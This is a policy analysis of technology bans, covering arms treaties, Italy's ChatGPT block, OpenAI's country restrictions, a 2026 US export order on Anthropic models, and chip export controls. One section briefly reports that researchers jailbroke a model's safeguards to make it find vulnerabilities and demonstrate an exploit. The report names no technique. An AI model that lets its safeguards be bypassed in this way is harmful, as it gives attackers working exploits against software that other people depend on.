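The main chokepoint in building a nuclear weapon is the explosive material. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and a weapons programme typically enriches uranium until about 90% of it is that isotope. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in a reactor and has to be separated from the used fuel. A physicist can learn how a bomb works from published sources, but producing either material requires large, specialised plants.

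Several states advanced their nuclear weapons programmes by obtaining equipment before suppliers controlled it adequately, or by using an alternative method. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls. Pakistan got around the controls by using enrichment designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands, and by buying parts from European companies. Khan's network later sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Iraq tried an enrichment method from the 1940s that suppliers had considered obsolete, and inspectors discovered the scale of the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

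These controls delayed programmes and made them more expensive. But they can't explain most of the restraint, because dozens of countries could build or acquire nuclear weapons today and choose not to. Emery-Xu and colleagues emphasise that the major powers protected states that complied and threatened those that didn't. For a small state, protection by a nuclear-armed ally is a substitute for having its own bomb. In the 1970s, for example, the United States pressed South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium, while American troops continued to defend the country.

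That arrangement depends on the continued support of powerful countries, which have sometimes made exceptions for friendly countries. India never joined the treaty and should therefore have been excluded from most nuclear trade, but the suppliers exempted it in 2008. Vermeer says that Atoms for Peace, a 1953 American initiative to share civilian nuclear technology, probably accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons, although it also produced important parts of the system that now limits them.

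### Weapons without a substitute

Non-proliferation is relatively attractive to the major powers because it preserves their lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that these countries behave very differently when an agreement would restrict their own weapons. They see no clear historical case of major powers agreeing to limit work on a powerful weapon unless they already had a substitute for it.

They base this on a list of arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century, and explain why the apparent exceptions don't count. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits putting nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing weapons for that purpose, and few people thought they would be militarily effective. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that would not have changed the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002, after the technology had begun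 to look viable. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their nuclear warheads when both already had enough to retaliate after any attack, so each additional warhead was worth little.

The reasoning is that a major power has no stronger ally to rely on if a rival cheats, so it would need to detect a violation in time to respond. If inspectors take six months to discover a secret programme and other countries need a year to respond, the treaty is safe only if the violator needs more than 18 months to gain a decisive advantage. Inspections thorough enough to give that much warning could reveal other military secrets, which is another reason for governments to refuse them.

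### Biological and chemical weapons

Governments agreed to ban biological weapons, which had limited military value for the major powers. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. A disease can spread to the attacker's own side, and the major powers already had nuclear weapons. British analysts at the time thought that germ weapons added almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. Governments signed the convention without provisions for verification because they didn't regard cheating as a critical threat.

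The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992. This history is evidence against the simple theory that states give up a weapon when they have a substitute, because the Soviet Union had plenty of nuclear weapons and wanted biological ones as well. Having a substitute may make governments willing to sign a treaty without making them comply with it.

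Chemical weapons are a better test, because armies used them extensively in the First World War and Iraq used them again in the 1980s. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, prohibits developing and possessing them, and international inspectors visit both military sites and private chemical plants. Members may not trade certain chemicals with non-members, which helped persuade American chemical companies to support ratification. Russia and the United States had the largest declared stockpiles. Russia finished destroying its own in 2017, and the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023.

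This outcome is still consistent with the claim about substitutes. Masks and protective suits had made gas less effective against a modern army, and both countries had nuclear weapons and accurate conventional ones. But the outcome weakens the broader idea that major powers won't accept intrusive inspections, since the United States, Russia and China all did. The ban has also sometimes been broken. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

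The claim about substitutes is also difficult to disprove, because hydrogen bombs are so destructive that they could count as a substitute for almost any weapon a nuclear power gives up. A fair test would require judging whether a substitute existed before knowing whether the treaty succeeded. It would also have to include weapons that governments quietly decided not to build, such as Edward Teller's 10-gigaton bomb, as well as those covered by treaties.

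### Which conditions look necessary

The ratings below are rough. Brazil's ban on genetically modified soybeans is there as a clear failure for comparison.

| | CFCs | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Brazil's soybeans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Easy to detect | Yes, but slowly | Mostly | No | Mostly | No |
| Good substitute | Yes | Yes, for protected allies | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a higher cost |
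| Large market | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No, China wanted approval |
| Shared norm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Penalties for non-members | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Little profit before completion | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Result | Nearly all production ended | Ten states built them | Vast secret programme | Declared stocks destroyed | Ban collapsed |

Of the conditions for a worldwide restriction, a tolerable substitute and a reasonable chance of detecting violations seem closest to necessary. Both were present for CFCs, nuclear weapons and chemical weapons. A substitute wasn't enough for restrictions on biological weapons or Brazilian soybeans, where cheating was hard to detect or punish.

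The other conditions seem helpful but not essential. CFCs had been profitable for decades before anyone restricted them, so a lack of early profit isn't necessary. A strong chokepoint matters a great deal for nuclear weapons, but the ozone treaty has survived even though small Chinese factories could make CFC-11. Penalties for non-members are most useful when other countries could gain by hosting the banned activity. A shared norm is the hardest condition to assess, because countries that have given something up also tend to start condemning it.

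A purely domestic ban can hold without a treaty or penalties for other countries. Germany could close its reactors on its own because it had only a few operators to supervise and could replace the electricity.

Three lasting successes provide very little evidence about which of the seven conditions matter. Suppose none of them mattered and each was present in half of all cases by chance. Any given condition would then have a 1/8 chance of appearing in all three successes, and there would be about a 61% chance that at least one of the seven did. A condition that looks necessary here could therefore easily have been present in all three by coincidence. More cases would help less than one might expect, because the conditions tend to occur together. For example, when a substitute is cheap, governments find it easier to accept inspections, agree on penalties and condemn anyone who still uses the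 old technology.

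## Bans on the use of AI systems

Most people use an AI model over the internet, on computers that its maker owns or rents, so a government that wants to stop them needs the cooperation of only that company. Detecting users is much harder, because those who hide their location look like customers in another country.

People use the phrase "AI ban" for several things. A government can order a company to stop offering a service in the country, as Italy did with ChatGPT in 2023. A company can refuse to serve a country, as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does with China, Russia and Iran. An institution such as a school can also forbid its members to use AI that is legal for everyone else. These can overlap. In Italy a regulator gave the order but OpenAI did the blocking, and in China the government restricts ChatGPT too.

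### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop offering ChatGPT in the country. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian users, responded to the authority's concerns, and resumed service on 28 April. If the ban was meant to make a foreign company address Italian privacy concerns, it seems to have worked within four weeks.

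It is harder to say whether Italians used less AI in those four weeks. Researchers have mostly studied software developers, because many work in public on GitHub, a website that stores code and records the time of every change. In April 2023 the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the block and then returned to normal. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs) rose at once, as did use of Tor, another network that hides a user's location. The economists concluded that developers had lost two days finding a way round the block.

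Kreitmeir and Raschky then replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which doesn't contain the result. They followed more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it, and found no significant change in the overall amount or quality of Italian output. Less experienced developers, defined as those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their suggested changes. Experienced developers produced about as much as before but closed fewer "issues", which are reports of bugs or requests for improvements.

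*Beyond Code*, a 2025 study of 88,022 users over 16 weeks, found that Italian developers' productivity fell immediately. Over the whole four-week block, their output was 6.4% lower than it would otherwise have been. Novices' output fell the most, the opposite of what the 2024 paper found.

| | First paper, 2023 | Revised paper, 2024 | *Beyond Code*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
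| Time studied after the block began | First business days | Four working days | Eight weeks, four of them after the block ended |
| Overall output | Down about 50% for two days | No significant change | Down 6.4% during the block |
| Less experienced developers | | More output, of better quality | Down 15.2% |
| More experienced developers | | Fewer issues closed | No significant change in output |

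The 2024 paper contradicts the popular version of the finding, that Italian programmers already depended on ChatGPT so heavily that losing it halved their work. It measures the change in the chance that a developer produces anything on a given day, with a margin of error from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. If output had halved for two days and then recovered, the average fall over four days would have been about 25%. The measures differ, since someone who writes half as much code still counts as active, but Kreitmeir and Raschky report broadly similar results when they count the amount of activity.

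It is less clear which of the two later studies to believe about novices. One defines them as the bottom quarter by time on GitHub, the other as roughly the newer half. A novice might also work better for a few days without a chatbot that makes mistakes, and then get stuck on a problem that the chatbot would have solved. *Beyond Code* argues that a four-day window is too short to capture such effects, but its own weekly estimates are uneven. The loss is clear in the first week, almost disappears by the third and returns in the fourth. Some of the fourth-week loss may have nothing to do with ChatGPT, because the Tuesday of that week was 25 April, a public holiday in Italy. The study adjusts for the holiday but not for people who also took the Monday off.

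The study's claim that ChatGPT increases knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, by 9.6% is even weaker. Knowledge sharing didn't fall significantly during the block. It rose above its pre-block level after the block ended, but Italians had access to ChatGPT in both periods, so some other change in Italy may explain the rise.

### A block on one product

None of this research measured how many Italians kept using ChatGPT, so the evasion rate is unknown. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in circumvention within days, although they note that many companies forbid VPNs on their devices and networks. *Beyond Code* tried to rule out evasion as a problem by looking only at the first week, on the assumption that few people had found a workaround by then, but the jump makes that assumption doubtful.

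People can also switch to a different AI product. Suppose, for illustration, that a government blocks a chatbot with 100 users. If 20 continue secretly, 50 switch to another AI product and 30 give up on AI, use of the chatbot falls by 80% but use of AI falls by only 30%. That may satisfy a regulator with a complaint against one company, but a government that wants less AI in the country would also have to block every good substitute.

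Italians had few alternatives to ChatGPT in April 2023. According to the 2024 paper, they could still use two rival chatbots, Claude and Bard. *Beyond Code* says that neither had launched in Italy, and its account is more convincing because it gives launch dates: July 2023 for Bard in the EU and May 2024 for Claude in Europe. Both papers say that developers could still use GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code. To see whether people had switched to it, *Beyond Code* compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it didn't. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported languages and 8.5% in the others. *Beyond Code* calls these declines similar and concludes that few people switched. But switching would also make output fall less in the supported languages, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule it out.

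Italy's experience is a poor guide to what a block would do now. People use AI for far more of their work than they did in early 2023, so losing it would be more disruptive, but they also have many more products to switch to.

### Companies that refuse to serve a country

OpenAI has kept a list of the countries it serves since it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Where There's a Will There's a Way*, tested whether scientists in countries not on the list used ChatGPT anyway. They couldn't see who used it, so they looked for its style in the abstracts of preprints, which are papers posted online before journal review.

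The researchers took abstracts that scientists had written before ChatGPT existed, asked ChatGPT to polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve", and underused others. The researchers tested the classifier on abstracts for which they knew the answer. It was right 97% of the time for biology and medicine and 94% of the time for arXiv, a preprint server used mainly for computer science, physics and mathematics. On a set that included published papers whose authors had declared their use of AI, it was right 99% of the time.

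Scientists in countries without access to ChatGPT used it more than scientists in countries with access. By August 2023 the classifier detected ChatGPT in about 12.6% of preprints. A few percentage points of that are probably false alarms, because the classifier also flagged between 2% and 4.5% of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. The false alarm rate was no higher for countries without access, so false alarms don't explain the higher use there.

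According to the study's abstract, ChatGPT use was "7.7% higher" in countries without access, which almost certainly means 7.7 percentage points. Detected use was 11.07% in countries with access and 12.6% overall. A relative increase of 7.7% would put use in the restricted countries at 11.9%, too low to produce that overall figure. An increase of 7.7 percentage points would put it at 18.8%, which produces the right average if the restricted countries wrote about a fifth of the preprints. Scientists there were therefore about 70% more likely to use ChatGPT on an abstract, a much bigger difference than most readers would take from "7.7% higher".

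The gap varies a lot by field and date. After adjusting for subject and month, Bao and colleagues found a gap of 7.9 points in biology and medicine but only 2.2 points on arXiv. They found no significant gap in either for about the first two months after ChatGPT's release, before Google announced a competitor. Workarounds may have needed a few months to spread. The gap opened before the Chinese company Baidu released its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August 2023, so Ernie Bot can't have caused it.

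This is good evidence that OpenAI's restrictions didn't keep ChatGPT away from scientists, but weak evidence of how much use they prevented. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, and almost all the others came from Russia and Iran. The study therefore mostly compares China with the rest of the world, and Chinese scientists differ from others in many ways besides their legal access to ChatGPT, above all in having to publish in a foreign language. A British biologist needs less help with an English abstract and might use ChatGPT only for code, which the classifier wouldn't detect.

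Bao and colleagues addressed this problem with a second comparison, limited to Asian countries where English isn't an official language. Use was again 2.2 points higher where OpenAI offered no access. This answers part of the objection, but China and South Korea also differ in how their universities reward publication and how quickly their scientists adopt new software. In August 2023, detected use in China was about 22%. If it would have been 30% with unrestricted access (a hypothetical figure), the restrictions prevented about a quarter of the use that would have occurred, and China would still have been far ahead of the other countries.

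A better test would follow countries whose status changed. Ukraine gained access in February 2023, Saudi Arabia that August, and Egypt, Vietnam and Cameroon in November. If the restriction had been limiting use, use should have jumped in each country soon after it gained access. These countries may have produced too few preprints for a reliable answer. Because they were added gradually, OpenAI's list also seems to have been a launch schedule for some countries rather than a lasting ban.

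All of these results are early, and the classifier would probably work less well on newer models whose output differs. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek also now offer popular chatbots of their own. An American company's refusal to serve China therefore mainly affects which AI people there use, and it leaves Chinese companies with customers who might have chosen ChatGPT.

### The American order of June 2026

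The US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Restricting use by citizenship is much harder than restricting it by country, and the models were withdrawn from everyone as a direct result.

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a firm that it needs a licence for a specified activity. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered any export, re-export or transfer within the country, including to Anthropic's own foreign-national employees. Chow (2026),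 in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, describes it as the first export control aimed at specific AI models. Earlier controls applied to the chips that run them.

The US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models took effect as soon as the company received it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but a French engineer in California may share one with an American colleague. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that all customers used the same cloud service, so enforcing the order selectively was impractical. Many users also never log in to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that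 other companies build the models into their own software, which may pass on requests from foreign staff automatically.

The government's reason was a method of "jailbreaking" Fable 5, or getting round its safeguards. According to an Axios report relayed by 9to5Mac, another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos alarmed officials, who had already tried and failed to stop the release. Anthropic says the source was researchers at Amazon, who got Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to show how to exploit one of them. Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order under which the government would vet the most advanced models for up to a month before release. The scheme was voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

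Lawyers doubted that the order was valid. The government didn't publish it, so Just Security inferred that it probably rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the department had often used for letters to chip companies. American rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", but someone who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer, not the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the letter covered the models and not particular outputs, and that the department has said potential access doesn't count as a release. No court had settled the question when the government lifted the order.

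The government eased the controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. Tech Policy Press quotes the new letter, which dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list "and their foreign national" employees. Anthropic therefore had to know only which organisation a user worked for, not the user's citizenship. Four days later the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the same period the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

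The order was extremely effective at shutting off the models. Anthropic held the only authorised copies, so one letter ended ordinary access for hundreds of millions of people within hours, and nobody could restore it by using a VPN. The Italian and Chinese restrictions had much less effect because ChatGPT kept running in the rest of the world. The order also cut off Americans, whom it wasn't meant to affect.

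The order probably did much less to keep the capability from foreigners. Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, and the government may have had worries that it didn't disclose. The order could also have mattered more for capabilities that only Mythos 5 had. But foreigners could still legally use GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's older models, and the government had no authority over Kimi.

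The order did change the product. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Without the order, a jailbreak report might still have led to a better filter, but perhaps not within 18 days.

### Schools and workplaces

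Institutions have different powers from governments. A school can control its own network and see what pupils are doing in class, but it can't order OpenAI to do anything.

In September 2026 the two largest school districts in the United States announced bans on student use of generative AI, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles's, which the district calls a moratorium, covers all students. Both districts can probably enforce their rules well during lessons but poorly during homework, when students use their own phones. A district that wants students to practise writing without AI help can achieve much of this by having them write in class.

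Teachers who try to enforce a homework ban with detection software may do more harm than good. Bao and colleagues tested two popular commercial detectors alongside their own classifier. On the set that included papers with declared AI use, GPTZero wrongly flagged no human-written text but missed 76% of the text that ChatGPT had edited. Among abstracts in biology and medicine, ZeroGPT missed 40% of those that ChatGPT had edited and wrongly flagged 39% of those that people had written themselves. In a class of 30 where six pupils had used ChatGPT, a detector with ZeroGPT's error rates would catch three or four of them and wrongly flag nine others. Detectors have changed since then, and school essays aren't scientific abstracts, but the models have also become better at writing like people.

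A complete ban also prevents uses that may help. A Stanford review covered in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026) found that students generally learned more when AI explained things or set them exercises than when it did their work for them, although neither use helped consistently. Only 52 of the 1,686 papers reviewed could test cause and effect, so districts are making these decisions with little evidence.

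Workplaces have also had trouble controlling AI use. Salesforce, a software company that sells AI products, titled a 2023 survey *More than Half of Generative AI Adopters Use Unapproved Tools at Work*. Those tools weren't necessarily forbidden, since some of the employers may have had no policy. Bans seem easier to enforce where the institution sees the finished work and cares about its quality. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned AI-generated answers because too many were wrong. Its moderators can delete a bad answer without proving that AI wrote it.

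Like Norway's rule for schools, these bans can succeed regardless of what others do. They cause almost no leakage and have almost no effect on the worldwide spread of AI.

### Models that anyone can download

Blocking a service doesn't stop people from using an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters and run them on their own computer, without creating an account or sending data across a border. The developer can't switch off those copies. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the Commerce Department's letter could have stopped Anthropic from distributing it further, but it couldn't have recalled the copies people had made in the three days since its release.

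The most capable models are still closed, so a government can keep people from using them for a while, but many tasks don't require them. American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to adapt, according to a November 2026 report by the Republican chairs of two US House committees. The Record described the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. It calls the trend a security risk and warns that removing the models later would take years.

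The chairs recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American alternatives, which is well short of a ban. Contractors are a realistic target because they have to disclose what they use and can lose their contracts for lying, whereas a ban on private use would require officials to find files on millions of computers. Similarly, American encryption controls had limited success against commercial products and very little against individuals who copied a program.

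A general ban on open-weight models would still reduce their use. Large companies mostly obey the law, app stores and download sites can remove a model, and many people would settle for a legal alternative that was nearly as good. The remaining users would be those with the strongest reasons to evade the ban, who may include the people the government is most worried about. They would also need suitable hardware. A laptop can run a small model, but the largest open-weight models need servers with several AI chips, so most people who use them rent access from a hosting company. A government can find such a company much more easily than a downloaded file.

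## Limits on AI chips and data centres

AI chips are much harder to copy than AI models. They cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to *Topic Overview* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Developers use tens of thousands of them to train the most capable models.

Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC also supplies two of the three critical components that Epoch AI tracks: the advanced silicon wafers and the packaging that joins a processor to its memory. The third, high-bandwidth memory, comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and one American one. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government with authority over any of these companies can restrict the supply of AI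 chips.

Finished chips are harder to control. A server with eight of them fits in a crate and looks like any other server on a customs form. The chips become easy to spot again when somebody installs thousands of them together, because a large AI data centre covers a huge site and uses as much electricity as a city.

### American controls on chips for China

The United States has repeatedly tightened and relaxed its controls on selling AI chips to China. Most of the dates below come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

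| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced chips |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits and covered more chips |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but announced in May that it would not enforce it |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, then relented in July |
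| December 2025 | Announced that it would allow sales of the much stronger H200 |
| January 2026 | Began to review H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Required licences for chips used in foreign data centres that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies, and for sales to five more countries |

Nvidia's H200 was the most powerful AI chip the United States had ever approved for China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. But the Chinese government then kept most H200s out. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries in July as negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Chinese regulators had already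 banned purchases of the H20 in 2025, ostensibly to promote domestic chips, according to IFP, an American think tank.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The company did not explain why.

The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using banned chips without importing them. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control bureau, says remote computing had made this increasingly possible. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Exports to five countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) now need licences, unless the buyer has its headquarters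 in the United States.

### How much computing China obtains

Chips differ greatly in computing power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is a chip that Nvidia first shipped in 2022, and a chip with twice its computing power counts as two.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It used two methods. In the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected schemes, which gave a median of about 530,000. In the second, it estimated how many smuggled chips dealers sell inside China, where selling them is legal, which gave a median of about 700,000.

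That agreement is only moderately reassuring, because both methods rely partly on the same journalism and Epoch AI had to guess what fraction of smuggling is detected (its range is 10–80%). A few large cases also account for most of the known total. One is an alleged $2.5 billion scheme for which American prosecutors arrested a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Another involves a Singaporean cloud company whose chips may not have gone to China.

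Other evidence points to large quantities of smuggled chips. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records to trace restricted Nvidia chips to universities and research institutions. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

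*No Red Flags*, by the chip analysts Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), gives the highest recent figure, saying that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would run roughly 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computation with the same power. The estimate is well above Epoch AI's median but within its range, and it covers most of a year more than Epoch AI's does.

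Nobody has a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, which was generally legal until a new rule in November. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That would buy 1.1 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's best chips at $40,000 each, with several times the computing power of all the chips smuggled through 2025. The forecast probably overstates the amount of renting, because Nvidia's revenue also includes networking equipment and the rule may put off customers who have no Chinese tenants. But renting could easily give Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling does.

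China's production of AI chips is growing from a low base. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the country's leading designer of these chips, will make 1.5 million in 2026. Their combined computing power would equal that of only 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's own production.

| Source of China's AI computing | Estimate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production | About 1.2 million H100-equivalents | To the end of 2025 |
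| Smuggled chips | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) | To the end of 2025 |
| Licensed H200 sales | $2.4 billion, or about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Huawei's production | 880,000 H100-equivalents | 2026 |
| Computing rented abroad | Unknown, possibly more than the smuggled chips provide | |

Another 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland, according to the Reuters report that AsiaOne carried. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion, since that many chips would cost several times as much. If the 600,000 figure is right, the Chinese government is holding back nearly as much computing power as smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

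Chinese companies legally owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Including the smuggled chips would raise that share to 8 or 9%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a similar figure based on customs records, with about 10% of AI computing ending up in China since 2022 and 72% in the United States. Neither figure includes the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad.

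### Lost computing or a stronger rival

Supporters of the controls think they have deprived China of a great deal of computing power, while critics think they have helped China build its own chip industry. Both could be right, because China loses computing power first and any gain in independence would come later.

Any estimate of how many chips the controls kept from China depends on a guess about what it would have bought without them. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and China had about 1.9 million of them, including smuggled chips. If China would otherwise have had 15% (an invented figure), it would have had 3.3 million, so the controls reduced its stock by 1.4 million. China offset an unknown part of that by renting chips. It might also have bought less than 15%, since its six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and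 Anthropic do together. But a shortage of chips may be one reason they earn so little.

The controls have also held back Chinese chipmakers. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's best chipmaking machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Huawei's best chip of 2026 has roughly half the computing power of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete the training, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

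The case that the controls backfired rests mainly on Huawei's growth. Its quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, an analysis by the consultancy Futurum. Huawei has also overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing. According to Epoch AI, this growth could reinforce itself, because Chinese developers who can't get Nvidia chips use Huawei's, find the faults in its software, and help it improve its products. SemiAnalysis expected the Chinese chipmaker SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

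But Huawei is less independent than its sales figures suggest. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled these parts, and Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out this year. Some of Huawei's growth would also have happened without the controls, because AI chip sales have boomed everywhere and China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022.

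For now, the computing lost to the controls looks larger than the computing gained. Even if the controls were responsible for every chip Huawei makes in 2026, that output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would be smaller than the illustrative loss of 1.4 million. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory. On very optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. If the controls do create a serious competitor, it will probably emerge in the 2030s.

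Huawei's output in 2027 will depend much less on stockpiled foreign memory. A fall in output that year would suggest that the earlier growth relied on the stockpile. Another doubling would show that the Chinese industry can grow without it, but not that the controls caused the growth. To test that, researchers could compare China's progress in advanced chips with its progress in older types that the controls don't cover. If it progressed equally fast in both, subsidies would be a better explanation than the controls.

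The relaxation of US export controls in January 2026 could have revealed what Chinese companies buy when they have a free choice, but Beijing restricted imports of the H200. The restriction shows that China's government is willing to give up computing power now to protect its own chipmakers. Part of the country's shortage in 2026 therefore results from Beijing's own decision and would continue even if Washington dropped every control.

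None of this has much effect on the world's total computing power. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) finds that chip production has become a binding constraint because demand is growing faster than factories can expand. A chip that Nvidia can't sell to China therefore goes to someone else, which makes leakage close to 1. Nvidia's interim chief executive likewise told investors in November that a backlog of orders would protect the company's overall revenue. The controls change who has the chips, as intended, but they would be a poor way to slow AI everywhere.

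### Singapore and Johor

Singapore's restrictions on data centres lasted much longer than its moratorium. The moratorium began in 2019 and ended in July 2022, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* (2026), but the government awarded only 80 megawatts of new capacity in 2023. A second round opened in December 2025 and offered at least 200 megawatts to operators that get at least half of their power from green sources. Together the two rounds average about 70 megawatts a year since the moratorium ended.

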